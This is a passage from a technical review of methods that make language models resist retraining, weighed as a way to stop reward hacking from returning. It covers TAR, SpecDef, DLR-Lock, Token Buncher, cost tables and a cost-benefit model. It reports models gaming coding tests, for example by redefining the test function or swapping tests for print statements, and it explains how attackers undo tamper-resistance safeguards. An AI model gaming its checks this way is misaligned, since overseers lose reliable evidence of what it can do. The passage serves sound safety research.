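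where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. By a standard result, the best possible $\pi$ for a given prompt gives an answer $y$ a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$. When a hack $h$ and a correct solution $c$ earn the same reward, the exponential terms cancel out:

$$\frac{\pi(h)}{\pi(c)} = \frac{\pi_0(h)}{\pi_0(c)}.$$

So fully optimized training with this penalty would preserve the starting model's ratio of hacks to honest solutions. If the starting model solves a puzzle honestly in 10% of attempts and hacks in 0.1%, the trained model would still produce 100 honest solutions for every hack. If the starting model solves a harder puzzle only once in 100,000 attempts and still hacks in 0.1%, the trained model would produce 100 hacks for every honest solution. Real runs stop before this optimum, and training on one puzzle affects behavior on others. But the formula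 shows why hard puzzles are risky, and why this kind of penalty can't be relied on to remove hacking that an earlier correction left behind.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* tested two penalties while training Qwen3-4B for 200 updates on medium and hard LeetCode problems. The grader gave three points if a program passed the real tests or if the model's own run_tests function ran without an error. The general penalty applied to the model's behavior under the training prompt, which told it to act as an expert Python programmer.

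The selective penalty, called persona-preserving regularization, applied only when the model had no system prompt, the opening instruction that sets its role:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\text{programmer prompt}) + w\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_0 \mid \text{no system prompt}).$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$ is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, and $w$ is the strength of the penalty. The model could change freely under the programmer prompt as long as its behavior without a system prompt stayed close to the original. The researchers set $w$ to 0.05 for both penalties and tested the models under four prompts, one of which told the model not to hack.

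| Training | Accuracy under the programmer prompt (%) | Average accuracy over four prompts (%) | Hacking rate across the prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0 | 39.5 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 45.4 | 44.0 | 42 to 55 |
| With the general penalty | 40.7 | 40.3 | 0 |
| With the selective penalty | 44.2 | 44.2 | 0 to 0.2 |

The general penalty stopped the hacking but also prevented most of the improvement, while the selective penalty kept the improvement. Without a penalty, the model hacked in 53.6% of its answers even when the prompt told it not to.

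The accuracy figures are less certain than the hacking rates. Under the programmer prompt, the selective penalty beat the general one by 3.5 points, about five of the 150 test problems, but results with the selective penalty varied by about as much between runs. The comparison may also be unfair to the general penalty, because the researchers tried strengths from 0.01 to 1 for the selective penalty but report only one for the general penalty. A weaker general penalty might have preserved more learning, but it might also have been too weak to stop the hacking. Wu and Tang used a penalty of the same type at a strength of 0.001, and their models still hacked.

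Somewhat surprisingly, the selective penalty worked under the programmer prompt, where it didn't directly apply. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning can reinforce a hack only after the model has tried it, and that the penalty makes such attempts rarer. Their supervised experiments support this explanation. When they trained Qwen3-4B on demonstrations of hacking, a similar penalty lowered the hacking rate under other prompts to 10.7%, but the rate under the training prompt was still 74.2%. The penalty may therefore be better at preventing a model from discovering a hack than at containing one it already uses. The ability to hack also remained. At the weakest setting, 7.6% of answers still contained hacking when the prompt described the loophole and encouraged its use.

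Both penalties are only analogies for obstruction, because they act during training by comparing the model with a stored copy of the starting model, and leave nothing in the finished weights to restrain later training. Still, the experiment suggests that resistance to all change tends to block skill along with hacking, and that more selective resistance can sometimes block one without the other. Nobody has shown how to build this particular selectivity into a model's weights.

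### Obstruction methods under reinforcement learning

Researchers have tested some obstruction methods under reinforcement learning, but with attackers who wanted harmful answers. *Token Buncher* describes a method designed for this setting, which limits the variety of answers that the training depends on. When the model is nearly certain what to write, its attempts are almost identical and earn almost the same reward, so their advantages are close to zero. The researchers prove a related bound on the gradient of the expected reward $J$:

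$$\lVert \nabla J \rVert \le C\sqrt{\bar{H}},$$

where $\bar{H}$ is the average entropy of the model's answers and $C$ is a constant. As the entropy approaches zero, so does the gradient, whatever the attacker rewards.

The developers train the model to give low-entropy refusals to harmful requests while keeping its usual behavior on harmless ones. They also add random noise to the probabilities of unlikely tokens. If an attacker shifts probability toward those tokens, the noise grows and the answers become gibberish.

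In one test, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO to answer harmful requests. Afterwards, 45% of the unprotected model's answers on a standard benchmark were harmful, compared with 0.75% for the model protected by *Token Buncher*. SEAM and RepNoise, which were designed to resist supervised attacks, did little, with rates of 42.5% and 48.5%. These and two other earlier methods stopped protecting the model within 50 steps. The researchers think they failed because reinforcement learning explores more freely than supervised fine-tuning, which moves toward fixed answers along a fairly predictable path that a defender can obstruct.

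The same study includes a small capability update, in which the researchers used reinforcement learning to train protected and unprotected versions of Qwen2.5-3B on school math. Accuracy rose steadily in both, with no large gap between them, and the protection against harmful training survived the update. This is the most direct evidence that a protected model can still improve through reinforcement learning.

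But school math differs greatly from requests for harmful help, so the method could lower entropy on the harmful requests without affecting the math. Reward hacking occurs on the same prompts that are used to teach programming. If a developer made the model nearly deterministic on programming puzzles, its 16 attempts at each would be almost identical, and it would learn neither to hack nor to program. A narrower version might lower entropy only at the point where a program could begin to redefine the tests, leaving the rest of the solution free to vary. Nobody seems to have tried this, and it would cover only hacks that start in a known place.

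Most other methods lack even this much evidence. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) reviewed fifteen defenses against harmful fine-tuning and found that researchers typically test them against a fixed run of supervised training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) similarly criticizes methods that train against simulated tampering, because each uses only a narrow class of attacks. No one appears to have published a test of SpecDef or DLR-Lock in a capability update through reinforcement learning.

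Results from supervised training may not carry over to reinforcement learning, because the two change different parts of a model. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after training. Reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92% of the stored weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning typically left less than 19% unchanged. Reinforcement learning updates also tended to avoid the directions in which a weight matrix stretches its inputs most (the principal directions) and to move through regions of lower curvature.

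SpecDef enlarges the singular values of those principal directions. If reinforcement learning continued to avoid them, it might remain stable at learning rates that break supervised fine-tuning, and SpecDef would then obstruct hacking and useful learning less than its published results suggest. But SpecDef reshapes the weights while preserving the outputs, which might change the path reinforcement learning takes so that it no longer avoids those directions. When Zhu and colleagues rotated a model's weights without changing its outputs, training no longer favored the same weights as before. They also found that forcing updates into the principal directions often made training collapse early.

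A low learning rate might not protect the update either. The *Token Buncher* experiments used a rate of $10^{-6}$, and at that rate the stronger SpecDef setting still made every supervised run diverge.

### Continued pretraining

Developers can also update a model by continuing its original training, next-token prediction, on large amounts of new text. In the closest published test of an obstruction method, Sakamoto and colleagues trained a DLR-Lock model on Wikipedia articles. Training took more computing resources and ended with a worse loss, but loss on Wikipedia text doesn't measure how well a model would learn a new programming language or a year of recent facts. The run was also small compared with a developer's update.

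*Token Buncher* excludes this kind of training from its threat model by assuming that the attacker lacks the resources for it. That is reasonable for a defense against outsiders, but a developer updating its own model has those resources, so the tests leave out the case that matters most here. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* suggests that applying tamper-resistance methods for longer, or during pretraining, might make them stronger. If that worked, it could also make continued pretraining harder, and a developer would need to measure both effects before using these methods during pretraining.

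## Reported costs to general capability

An obstructed model may give worse answers or run more slowly than the original at release, and it may also learn less from later training. Papers on obstruction usually report general benchmark scores from before any retraining, which measure only the loss at release. SpecDef loses almost nothing at release but blocks later training almost completely. At least one other method seems to lose more at release but interfere less with later training.

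### Scores before and after obstruction

The most widely reported benchmark is MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* gives MMLU scores for three TAR models, each trained against simulated attacks on one hazardous subject. Each score leaves out MMLU subjects related to the protected one, so the original model's score varies slightly across the three comparisons. A fourth TAR model protects refusals of harmful requests, and its developers tested it on MT-Bench, in which a judge model grades conversations out of 10. Sakamoto and colleagues tested Qwen3-0.6B before and after DLR-Lock replaced its feed-forward blocks with long chains of thin layers.

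| Method | Test | Original | Obstructed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR, biology | MMLU (%) | 67.3 | 54.9 | −12.4 |
| TAR, chemistry | MMLU (%) | 68.2 | 57.9 | −10.3 |
| TAR, cybersecurity | MMLU (%) | 68.2 | 55.8 | −12.4 |
| TAR, refusals | MT-Bench (out of 10) | 8.1 | 6.3 | −1.8 |
| DLR-Lock | MMLU (%) | 40.3 | 36.8 | −3.5 |
| DLR-Lock | Science questions, ARC-Easy (%) | 55.9 | 50.7 | −5.2 |
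| DLR-Lock | Science questions, ARC-Challenge (%) | 33.7 | 29.0 | −4.7 |
| DLR-Lock | Everyday situations, HellaSwag (%) | 47.3 | 43.5 | −3.8 |
| DLR-Lock | Yes-or-no questions, BoolQ (%) | 63.8 | 63.8 | 0 |

MMLU questions have four options, so a model that only guessed would still score about 25%. A fairer measure of the loss is the share of the above-chance score that disappears:

$$\frac{\text{before} - \text{after}}{\text{before} - 25}.$$

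By this measure, the three TAR models lost between 24% and 29%. DLR-Lock lost 23%, even though its drop in points was only about a third as large, because the small Qwen model started with a much lower score.

TAR's developers call the trade-off modest. The four other methods they compared reduced MMLU scores by at most 2.3 points, but fine-tuning undid their effects far more easily than TAR's.

TAR's measured loss is larger on MMLU-Pro, a harder test that has up to ten options per question and requires more reasoning. Hossain and colleagues found that the original Llama model scored about 45% and a published TAR model scored 18%. Format explains part of the gap. In 22% of its responses, the TAR model wrote out an answer without the letter that the prompt asked for, and the automatic grader marked it wrong. When a judge model graded the same responses by their meaning, the score rose to 24%,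 still about 21 points below the original model. The paper's main text attributes 8 points to format, though the rise from 18% to 24% is only 6.

DLR-Lock shows that perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, can miss a loss of general capability. The locked model and the original both had a perplexity of 14.9 on the web text that Sakamoto and colleagues used for locking, but the locked model scored 3.5 points lower on MMLU.

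Some of DLR-Lock's capability loss probably comes from the text used for locking. Sakamoto and colleagues didn't have Qwen's original training data, so they taught the chains to imitate the model on different text. When they pretrained their own models and locked them using the same text, those models stayed closer to their originals after the same amount of locking training. A developer locking its own model would have the original training data, so it might lose less capability than the table suggests.

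In Wang and colleagues' results, SEAM, which causes harmful training to damage the model, lowered scores on general tests by about a point or less before any attack.

### Why a control is needed

Protective methods also put a model through a lot of ordinary training, which may be the cause of any loss of general capability. Hossain and colleagues found a clear case when they tested CTRL, a method that rewrites training data so that the model finds the answers more predictable, on the theory that safe answers tend to be predictable. After CTRL, the MMLU-Pro scores of their Llama-3-8B models fell from about 40% to about 8%. Given a few worked examples followed by a new question, the instruction-tuned model kept repeating the answer to one of the examples.

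Hossain and colleagues then fine-tuned the same model on the same mixture of data without CTRL's rewriting. This model also repeated the examples. When the prompt contained no worked examples, the CTRL model scored 8% and the plainly fine-tuned model scored 3%, so the rewriting can't explain most of the collapse. Hossain and colleagues suspect the training settings or the choice of data. They had already cut the training from the original paper's 50 passes through the data to 5, because 50 made the model forget too much.

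Without the control, anyone reading the scores would have blamed CTRL for a loss of more than 30 points. The cost of a method's distinctive step is

$$\text{score after plain training on the same data} - \text{score after the method},$$

which can be much smaller than the difference from the original model. A user who downloads the finished model bears the whole loss either way, but a developer needs to know which part to fix.

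This control doesn't fully rule out damage to capability from CTRL's rewriting. Both models scored below the roughly 10% that guessing would give on MMLU-Pro, so any further damage from the rewriting wouldn't have been visible. The rewriting did affect the CTRL model's answers, about a fifth of which contained phrases such as "Rewritten response" that came from the instructions for rewriting the data. A better control would use settings under which plain training preserves most of the score.

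The same kind of control would be useful for TAR. Comparing TAR with a copy that went through all of its training except the simulated attacks would show how much of the 12-point loss comes from tamper resistance itself.

The capability loss from a defense also depends on its settings, so a published loss is best read as the result for one configuration. Hossain and colleagues searched for better settings for two defenses on three models, and the loss shrank in five of the six cases. With the Booster defense, for example, the drop in MMLU-Pro on Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from 14 points to 8. They chose settings that reduced harmfulness after a weak attack, without considering capability, so a search that included capability might reduce the loss further.

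### Running time and size

DLR-Lock adds little arithmetic to running a model, but it adds that arithmetic as a long chain of small calculations, which use a processor less efficiently than a few large ones. Sakamoto and colleagues wrote software to reduce the resulting delay, then measured how long a locked Qwen3-8B took to process its input. Each run covered about 32,000 tokens, divided into texts of different lengths.

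| Thin layers per chain | Texts of 1,024 tokens | 8,192 tokens | 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 143 | 2.35 times the original | 1.64 | 1.22 |
| 71 | 1.63 | 1.29 | 1.10 |
| 35 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.04 |
| 17 | 1.09 | 1.04 | 1.02 |

The delay matters less for long texts because attention, which DLR-Lock does not change, takes up more of the total time.

Shorter chains run faster but obstruct retraining less. Between the top and bottom rows of the table, the width of each thin layer rises from 128 to 1,024. The extra memory needed for straightforward training depends on the model's width divided by the thin layer's width, so the fastest version loses about seven-eighths of the guaranteed increase in memory.

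These times cover reading the input, not generating the reply, which a model does one token at a time. Even with the special software, a single chain timed on its own took roughly two to five times as long as the original block, and the gap was widest for small models and small batches. Someone running the model for a single user with small batches, or on a system that can't use the special software, might notice a larger delay than the table shows.

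SpecDef, which enlarges some singular values and adds layers to cancel the effect, is quick to apply. Rosati and colleagues treated ten layers of a model with 20 billion weights in under 15 seconds. But the added layers make the model larger. Treating every layer of a model with 360 million weights increased its size to 876 million. Their main experiments changed only five matrices, which should add far fewer weights.

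### Unchanged scores and blocked training

SpecDef has the best benchmark results of the methods here. Rosati and colleagues tried multipliers of 1,000, 100,000 and one billion, and no score on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag, WinoGrande or hazardous biology changed by more than a point. The changes didn't grow with the multiplier, so they look like rounding error or noise. Yet a multiplier of 10,000 was enough to make every run diverge in the main relearning experiment.

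SpecDef is designed to keep a model's outputs the same, and benchmark scores depend only on those outputs. The original and obstructed models will therefore score nearly the same on any benchmark, even if only the original can still learn.

This argument has one gap, which is that Rosati and colleagues' language-model runs used hazardous biology and harmful answers, not harmless data. SpecDef's design gives good reason to expect that training on harmless data would diverge too, and a run to show whether it does would take little compute.

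T-Vaccine may have the opposite profile to SpecDef, whose benchmark scores don't guarantee that a model can still be trained. T-Vaccine models may perform poorly on release but well after fine-tuning. The method gives selected layers safety training while disturbing the model's internal representation of harmful text. Hossain and colleagues found that it cut the MMLU-Pro scores of their Llama-3-8B models to about 8%, much as CTRL did. With no worked examples in the prompt, the instruction-tuned model refused too many questions and got others wrong. But when they repeated one of the original paper's experiments on the older Llama-2-7B, the protected model reached 91.2% accuracy on the task it was fine-tuned for. The original paper measured usefulness only after this kind of fine-tuning, so T-Vaccine's developers may not have intended the model to work well before it. The two results come from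 different base models, so the contrast is suggestive at best. Still, a good score after fine-tuning evidently doesn't guarantee that the model is usable on release.

SpecDef also has a drawback for released models that its benchmark table doesn't show. People who run open-weight models on modest hardware often quantize them, storing each weight with less precision to save memory. Rosati and colleagues tested quantization as a way an attacker might undo SpecDef and found that it immediately made the model numerically unstable. They consider this an advantage, but it could mean that a user with an ordinary graphics card can run the original model and can't run the SpecDef version at all.

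### Combining safety and capability in one number

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, propose a score that follows a model throughout an attack. Measurements taken only before and after can hide large differences: a model that stays safe for 400 steps and then fails is harder to attack than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up in the same state. They fine-tune each model on hazardous data for 500 steps and test it every 100. Safety, $S(t)$, is the share of hazardous-biology questions the model gets wrong after $t$ steps. Capability, $C(t)$, is its average accuracy on three general tests. The tamper resistance integral is

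$$\text{TRI} = \int_0^T S(t)\,C(t)\,dt.$$

The published values all lie between 0 and 1, so they must be averages over the run.

TRI multiplies safety by capability at each point in the attack before integrating, so a model scores well only if it is safe and capable at the same time. Suppose a model is perfectly safe but useless for the first half of the attack, then fully capable but unsafe for the second half. Its average safety and average capability are both 0.5, and multiplying those averages would give 0.25, but its TRI is 0 because either safety or capability is 0 at every point.

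Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model with no special protection, had the highest TRI of the eleven models, at 0.358. The TAR model had the lowest, at 0.145 (the text gives 0.161). Its average safety during the attacks was 0.917 and its average capability only 0.144. A model that guessed among four options would get 75% of the hazardous questions wrong, for a safety of 0.75, and would have a capability of about 0.25. Its TRI would be about 0.19, higher than the TAR model's. The TAR model was less accurate than guessing on both the hazardous and the capability questions, probably because it often failed to give a valid answer. This would also raise its safety score, because the metric counts an invalid answer to a biology question as safe.

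Small differences in the ranking mean little. Dahlgren and Muhamed used the same 100 questions from each benchmark every time, so a safety score near 0.5 could be off by about 0.1 in either direction. A model protected by latent adversarial training scored 0.321, and the unprotected comparison model scored 0.316. The protected model also came from Llama 3, while the comparison model was Llama 3.1.

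A more basic limitation for anyone interested in trainability is that the metric uses only adversarial training. A hypothetical model with a safety of 0.75, a capability of 0.6 and weights that could not change at all would have a TRI of 0.45, higher than any model in the ranking, although nobody could correct or customize it. A SpecDef model that broke down early in the attack would score far lower, perhaps around 0.19, but would be just as useless to someone trying to train it on harmless data. To tell whether a defense blocks only harmful training or all training, a tester would have to repeat the whole run on harmless data and record how much the model learned.

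### What a complete report would measure

No paper on TAR, DLR-Lock or SpecDef seems to have measured both kinds of cost fully. A developer considering one of these methods for a model that used to hack its tests would want at least the following:

1. Scores before and after obstruction on several kinds of test, with their uncertainty and the score that guessing would give. Hossain and colleagues compared benchmarks across 48 combinations of model and attack. When MMLU-Pro fell by at least 10%, tests of mathematics, conversation, instruction-following and harder programming usually fell by at least 10% too. A test of simple Python tasks fell less, so it could make a damaged coding model look healthy.
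2. The share of answers that fail only because of their format, and the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.
3. The same scores for a control model that received the same data and the same amount of training, without the method's distinctive step.
4. Memory use and speed, both for reading input and for writing replies, including after quantization.
5. Learning curves on harmless tasks for the original and the obstructed model, in steps and in computing time, with a separate search for the best learning rate for each. General scores after this training would show whether the model had learned the new task at the expense of older abilities.
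6. For a coding model, the share of problems it solves with the tests locked, alongside its hacking rate. A model that has become worse at programming may also hack less, simply because it can no longer write a hack that runs.

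## How long obstruction lasts and whom it stops

Obstruction has drawbacks for users and developers whether or not anyone tries to bring the reward hacking back. Its benefit is a delay in relearning, and with most published methods that delay is short if someone is determined to overcome it. But reward hacking often returns by accident, and an obstruction that a skilled attacker could undo might still prevent that when a company doesn't know the obstruction is there.

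### Determined attackers

Hossain and colleagues designed *TamperBench* to measure how harmful a determined attacker could make a published model. Five of their 21 models had added defenses. Two of the nine kinds of tampering were fine-tuning on harmless data, and the rest were deliberate attacks. For each model and kind of tampering, the researchers ran 40 trials with different training settings and kept the most harmful result. They counted a trial only if the model kept at least 90% of its original MMLU-Pro score, since a model that agrees to everything but can't answer competently is of little use to an attacker.

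The harmfulness score ran from 0 to 1 and reflected whether the model complied with harmful requests and how specific and convincing its answers were. For every model, at least one attack produced a score above 0.74. The highest scores for undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights were between 0.86 and 0.90. The defense TAR lowered the highest score by 0.12 compared with the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but it had already reduced the model's MMLU-Pro score by more than half. CRL, a defense that barely changed the MMLU-Pro score, lowered the highest harmfulness score by only 0.01.

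The researchers also tried a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. Some defenses helped against it once the researchers had tuned the defenses' settings. Booster, for example, lowered harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Under the full-strength attack, every model with a tuned defense still reached a harmfulness of at least 0.82.

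The weak attack is closer to an accident, such as a company training on data with a few bad examples. But it is an imperfect guide to reward hacking, because the share of hacked examples can grow during reinforcement learning, while a fine-tuning dataset that is 2% harmful stays 2% harmful.

### The length of the delay

In their comparison of methods for making a model forget hazardous biology, Rosati and colleagues counted the training steps each model needed to score above 60% again. ELM makes a model forget but isn't designed to resist retraining, so it is a useful comparison for TAR. (These runs are separate from the SpecDef experiment, so the ELM figures differ slightly from the earlier ones.)

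| Learning rate | Ordinary model (starts at 48%) | ELM (starts at 20%) | TAR (starts at 29%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 93 steps | 120 | below 60% after 510 |
| $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 30 | 33 | 126 |
| $8 \times 10^{-6}$ | 20 | 30 | 76 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 20 | 23 | 66 |
| $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 10 | 20 | 66 |

The ordinary model starts ahead because its biology knowledge was never removed. The ELM model starts lower than the TAR model but still reaches the target first at every learning rate. At the four higher rates, TAR adds between 43 and 93 steps. TAR works much better at the lowest rate, where the model had reached only 31% when the experiment ended, but an attacker can choose a higher rate.

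In the *Token Buncher* experiments, four earlier defenses failed within 50 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. Reinforcement learning often uses rates that low, so the low rate may not help TAR.

According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, developers of defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples of harmful fine-tuning, but the best result under independent testing is only several hundred steps. Even an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

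A few dozen extra steps would do little to prevent accidental relearning either. Wu and Tang's models began replacing their tests with print statements at around step 25. If TAR's delay carried over to that setting, which is far from certain, the hack would appear at around step 70 to 120, and reinforcement learning on coding tasks commonly runs for hundreds of steps.

A measured delay also depends on how the weights are scaled. In their later paper on information removal, Rosati and colleagues rescaled the model trained on filtered data without changing its outputs, and its typical relearning time fell from 150 steps to 125, the same as for the unfiltered model. They conclude that any guaranteed minimum delay, $B$, has to satisfy

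$$B \le \inf_g \tau(g),$$

where $\tau(g)$ is the relearning time for version $g$ of the model, and the versions all give the same outputs. In other words, the guarantee can be no longer than the relearning time of the fastest version. Tests on the released weights alone can therefore overstate the protection against someone willing to modify them first.

### The cost of undoing SpecDef

SpecDef did far better than TAR in ordinary retraining, since at its stronger setting every run on hazardous biology diverged. But Rosati and colleagues also prove that an informed person can undo this kind of obstruction at a cost that grows only in proportion to the size of the model. Suppose the largest singular value in a network of $n$ layers is $M$. Someone who knows the method can reduce it to

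$$M^{1/k}$$

by adding at most $(k-1)n$ layers, which makes the network up to about $k$ times as deep.

The defender can raise $M$ with almost no effort, but this hardly helps, because the effort needed to undo the obstruction grows only with the logarithm of $M$. For example, if ordinary training works with singular values up to 100, an $M$ of one million requires $k = 3$. Squaring $M$ to a trillion raises $k$ only to 6.

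Rosati and colleagues tested the result on a model with 360 million weights after applying SpecDef to all its layers. Undoing the obstruction made the model about 4 times larger when the multiplier was 100,000 and about 10 times larger when it was 10 million. At the larger multiplier, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. In a separate test on a model with 8 billion weights and one obstructed layer, relearning after the obstruction was undone took 30 to 130 steps, compared with 80 for a model that had never been obstructed. They also acknowledge that SpecDef doesn't hide its changes, so reversing it may be easier than the theorem implies.

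According to a companion theorem, changing the weight matrices is the only way to raise curvature without limit in standard networks, so a more sophisticated version of SpecDef would have the same weakness. DLR-Lock differs because much of its effect comes from making each training step use more resources.

Another group has since found much the same pattern in Evo 1, a model trained on DNA sequences. In *Safeguarding open-weight genomic foundation models through weight locking*, Karatzikos, Vasilopoulou and colleagues (2026) applied SpecDef's method to try to stop people from teaching such models about viruses that infect humans. Ordinary fine-tuning of the obstructed model made it worse than before at two of three virus-related tasks. An attacker who knew how the method worked recovered the ability to predict whether a virus causes disease, but needed more computing power.

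### The dilemma

If a skilled person can undo an obstruction to correct a model, a skilled attacker can also undo it to bring the bad behavior back. An obstruction that nobody can undo would stop the attacker, but it would also stop people who discover that the model still has a fault from removing the obstruction to correct it.

Rosati and colleagues distinguish between a safety setting, in which nobody is trying to defeat the obstruction, and a security setting, in which someone is. They recommend their method only for the safety setting, which they say includes reward hacking. The dilemma looks milder there, because the obstruction has to stop only people who aren't looking for a way around it, and anyone who needs to correct the model can learn how to undo it.

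For reward hacking, though, the person who needs to train the model is often the one who might bring the hacking back. For example, a company that wants a better coding model might download an obstructed one and train it against tests without knowing that they have loopholes. When training fails, the company will look for the cause and probably find a published fix. This is the social pressure that the immunization framework predicts. Once the company applies the fix, the model can learn to hack again. The failed run may have served as a warning, but a note in the model's documentation could have done the same without blocking training.

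### Advantages the developer might have

The dilemma would be easier to resolve if the people who should be able to retrain a model had something others lacked. The main candidates are a secret, more computing power, better data and an unobstructed copy of the model.

A secret method isn't a good basis for protection. Sakamoto and colleagues designed DLR-Lock according to Kerckhoffs's principle, the cryptographic rule that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. The principle does allow a secret key, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes early work on encrypting a model's weights so that only authorized people can run or modify it. Nobody has yet demonstrated this on a frontier model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that a related approach, computing directly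 on encrypted data, can so far handle only models with tens of millions of weights. A key would also give control to whoever holds it. A hospital that found a fault in its copy would have to ask the developer for help, and anyone who leaked the key would end the protection for everyone.

DLR-Lock relies on the legitimate developer having more computing power than an attacker. Sakamoto and colleagues define a locked model as one that takes at least $\kappa$ times as many processor hours to adapt as the original. They estimated a minimum $\kappa$ of 6.4 in their Wikipedia test, which a large developer can manage. But a small company correcting its coding assistant may have much less computing power than a government or a criminal group. There is also a limit to $\kappa$, because at some point training a comparable model from scratch takes less computing power than adapting the locked one.

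People can also share the cost. Suppose that recovering an ordinary model from the locked one costs $R$ and that a typical training job on the ordinary model costs $T$. Recovery pays for itself after

$$n = \frac{R}{(\kappa - 1)\,T}$$

jobs. As an illustration, if $R$ is $1 million, $T$ is $10,000 and $\kappa$ is 6.4, that is about 19 jobs. Sakamoto and colleagues found that recovery costs roughly as much as the original locking, which they consider a serious barrier. It is one for a single user, but a popular model may have thousands, and many of those with a reason to pay for an unlocked version would have no bad intentions.

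Recovery works better with text similar to the data the developer used to train or lock the model, and often only the developer has such text. This helps the developer little, because it also has the original model and doesn't need to recover it. Lack of data is even less of a barrier to relearning reward hacking. An attacker who wants a model to know about pathogens has to find suitable text, but a model can get all the examples of hacking it needs from a coding environment with a loophole.

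The remaining option is for the developer to keep an unobstructed copy, correct it, then obstruct the result and release it. The obstruction step takes seconds with SpecDef, but after each correction TAR would require hundreds of rounds of simulated attacks, and DLR-Lock would require a long period of training the replacement layers. The developer also has to protect the copy from theft. Whether keeping a copy solves the problem depends on who needs to train the model and whether the developer can replace the versions already in use.

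### A closed model that only its developer trains

Here, the developer is the one most likely to reintroduce reward hacking, usually by accident during a capability update, and also has to correct it. The developer can withdraw a bad release, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

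Keeping a private unobstructed copy makes correction as easy as before, but removes most of the reason for obstruction. The developer will use the copy for the next capability update because it learns faster, and nothing in the copy prevents hacking from returning. Training the obstructed version instead would keep the protection but slow the update. Obstruction might still be useful if someone stole the released weights, although a thief able to steal them could probably undo it.

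### A fine-tuning service

Customers of a fine-tuning service send data or a scoring program, and the provider trains the model without giving them the weights. A customer might bring back reward hacking on purpose, or by accident through a flawed scoring program. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that closed models are also vulnerable if customers can fine-tune them. It cites an experiment in which fine-tuning a model on as few as ten examples through OpenAI's service, for less than $0.20, compromised the model's safety training.

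The provider has to correct faults in the shared model, while either the provider or the customer may correct a customer's version. An unobstructed copy works well for the shared model, because the provider can correct it and start every new job from the result. It works less well for existing customers, because their versions contain both the old model's fault and their own improvements. They may have to train again from the corrected model.

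A provider also has alternatives to obstruction. Hossain and colleagues note that many defenses act during fine-tuning or repair the model afterwards, and that these mainly suit providers that control the training. SafeGrad, for example, removes the part of an update that conflicts with safe behavior. The provider can also inspect scoring programs for loopholes and test each trained model for hacking before the customer uses it. Obstruction could add another layer of protection, and the provider could offer trusted customers the unobstructed copy if obstruction hindered their work.

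### Published weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can bring the hacking back or may need to correct it. Tse and colleagues describe four groups who might use a published model: ordinary users, who rely on existing tools and don't change the weights; skilled developers with a single machine; professional teams; and organizations with resources comparable to the developer's. Obstruction is most likely to stop the skilled developers, since ordinary users don't retrain the model and the two larger groups have more resources to overcome it. But a professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download.

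A private copy helps much less with open-weight models. The developer can correct it and publish a new version but can't recall the old one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that, as of early 2026, people were downloading OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month. A correction reaches only the users who install it. Some will hesitate because they have already customized the old version, and if that version is obstructed, they can't easily apply the correction to it themselves. Users who find a fault that the developer doesn't consider important have no private copy to correct.

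Releasing a model in stages would reduce the risk of obstructing it too early. Tse and colleagues describe how the Chinese company Z.AI first gave its GLM-5.3 model to vetted security partners, then opened wider access through its own service, and published the weights last. A developer could leave a model unobstructed during the early stages, correct any reward hacking the testers found, and apply the obstruction just before publishing the weights. Some faults will still be discovered later. Anthropic, for example, did not find an incident from January until August.

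### Comparing the expected costs

A simple calculation shows which quantities matter. Let $p_0$ be the probability that reward hacking returns without obstruction and $p_1$ the probability with it. $H$ is the harm if it does return. With probability $q$, the model turns out to need another correction, which ordinarily costs $K$. Obstruction multiplies that cost by $C$ and makes the correction fail with probability $f$, in which case the remaining fault causes a loss $L$. $B$ covers everything else, including slower customization and any loss of general capability. Assuming that correction always succeeds on an ordinary model, the expected costs are

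$$\text{without obstruction: } p_0 H + qK$$

$$\text{with obstruction: } p_1 H + q(CK + fL) + B.$$

Obstruction is worthwhile when

$$(p_0 - p_1)H > q\left[(C-1)K + fL\right] + B.$$

The numbers in this table are illustrative, not estimates for any real model. They come from setting $H$ to $1 million, $K$ to $20,000, $L$ to $400,000 and $q$ to 50%. In the first two rows, the developer or provider makes corrections on an unobstructed copy, so $C = 1$ and $f = 0$. In the last row, $C = 5$ and $f = 30\%$.

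| Setting | Chance that hacking returns | Harm avoided | Extra cost of correction | Other costs ($B$) | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, updated from the copy | 30% either way | $0 | $0 | $10,000 | −$10,000 |
| Fine-tuning service | 20% falls to 10% | $100,000 | $0 | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Published weights | 40% falls to 30% | $100,000 | $100,000 | $60,000 | −$60,000 |

If the developer of the closed model updated the obstructed version instead, the chance of hacking might fall from 30% to 10%, avoiding $200,000 of expected harm. But if the update would normally cost $100,000 and obstruction made it 6.4 times as expensive, the developer would pay an extra $540,000.

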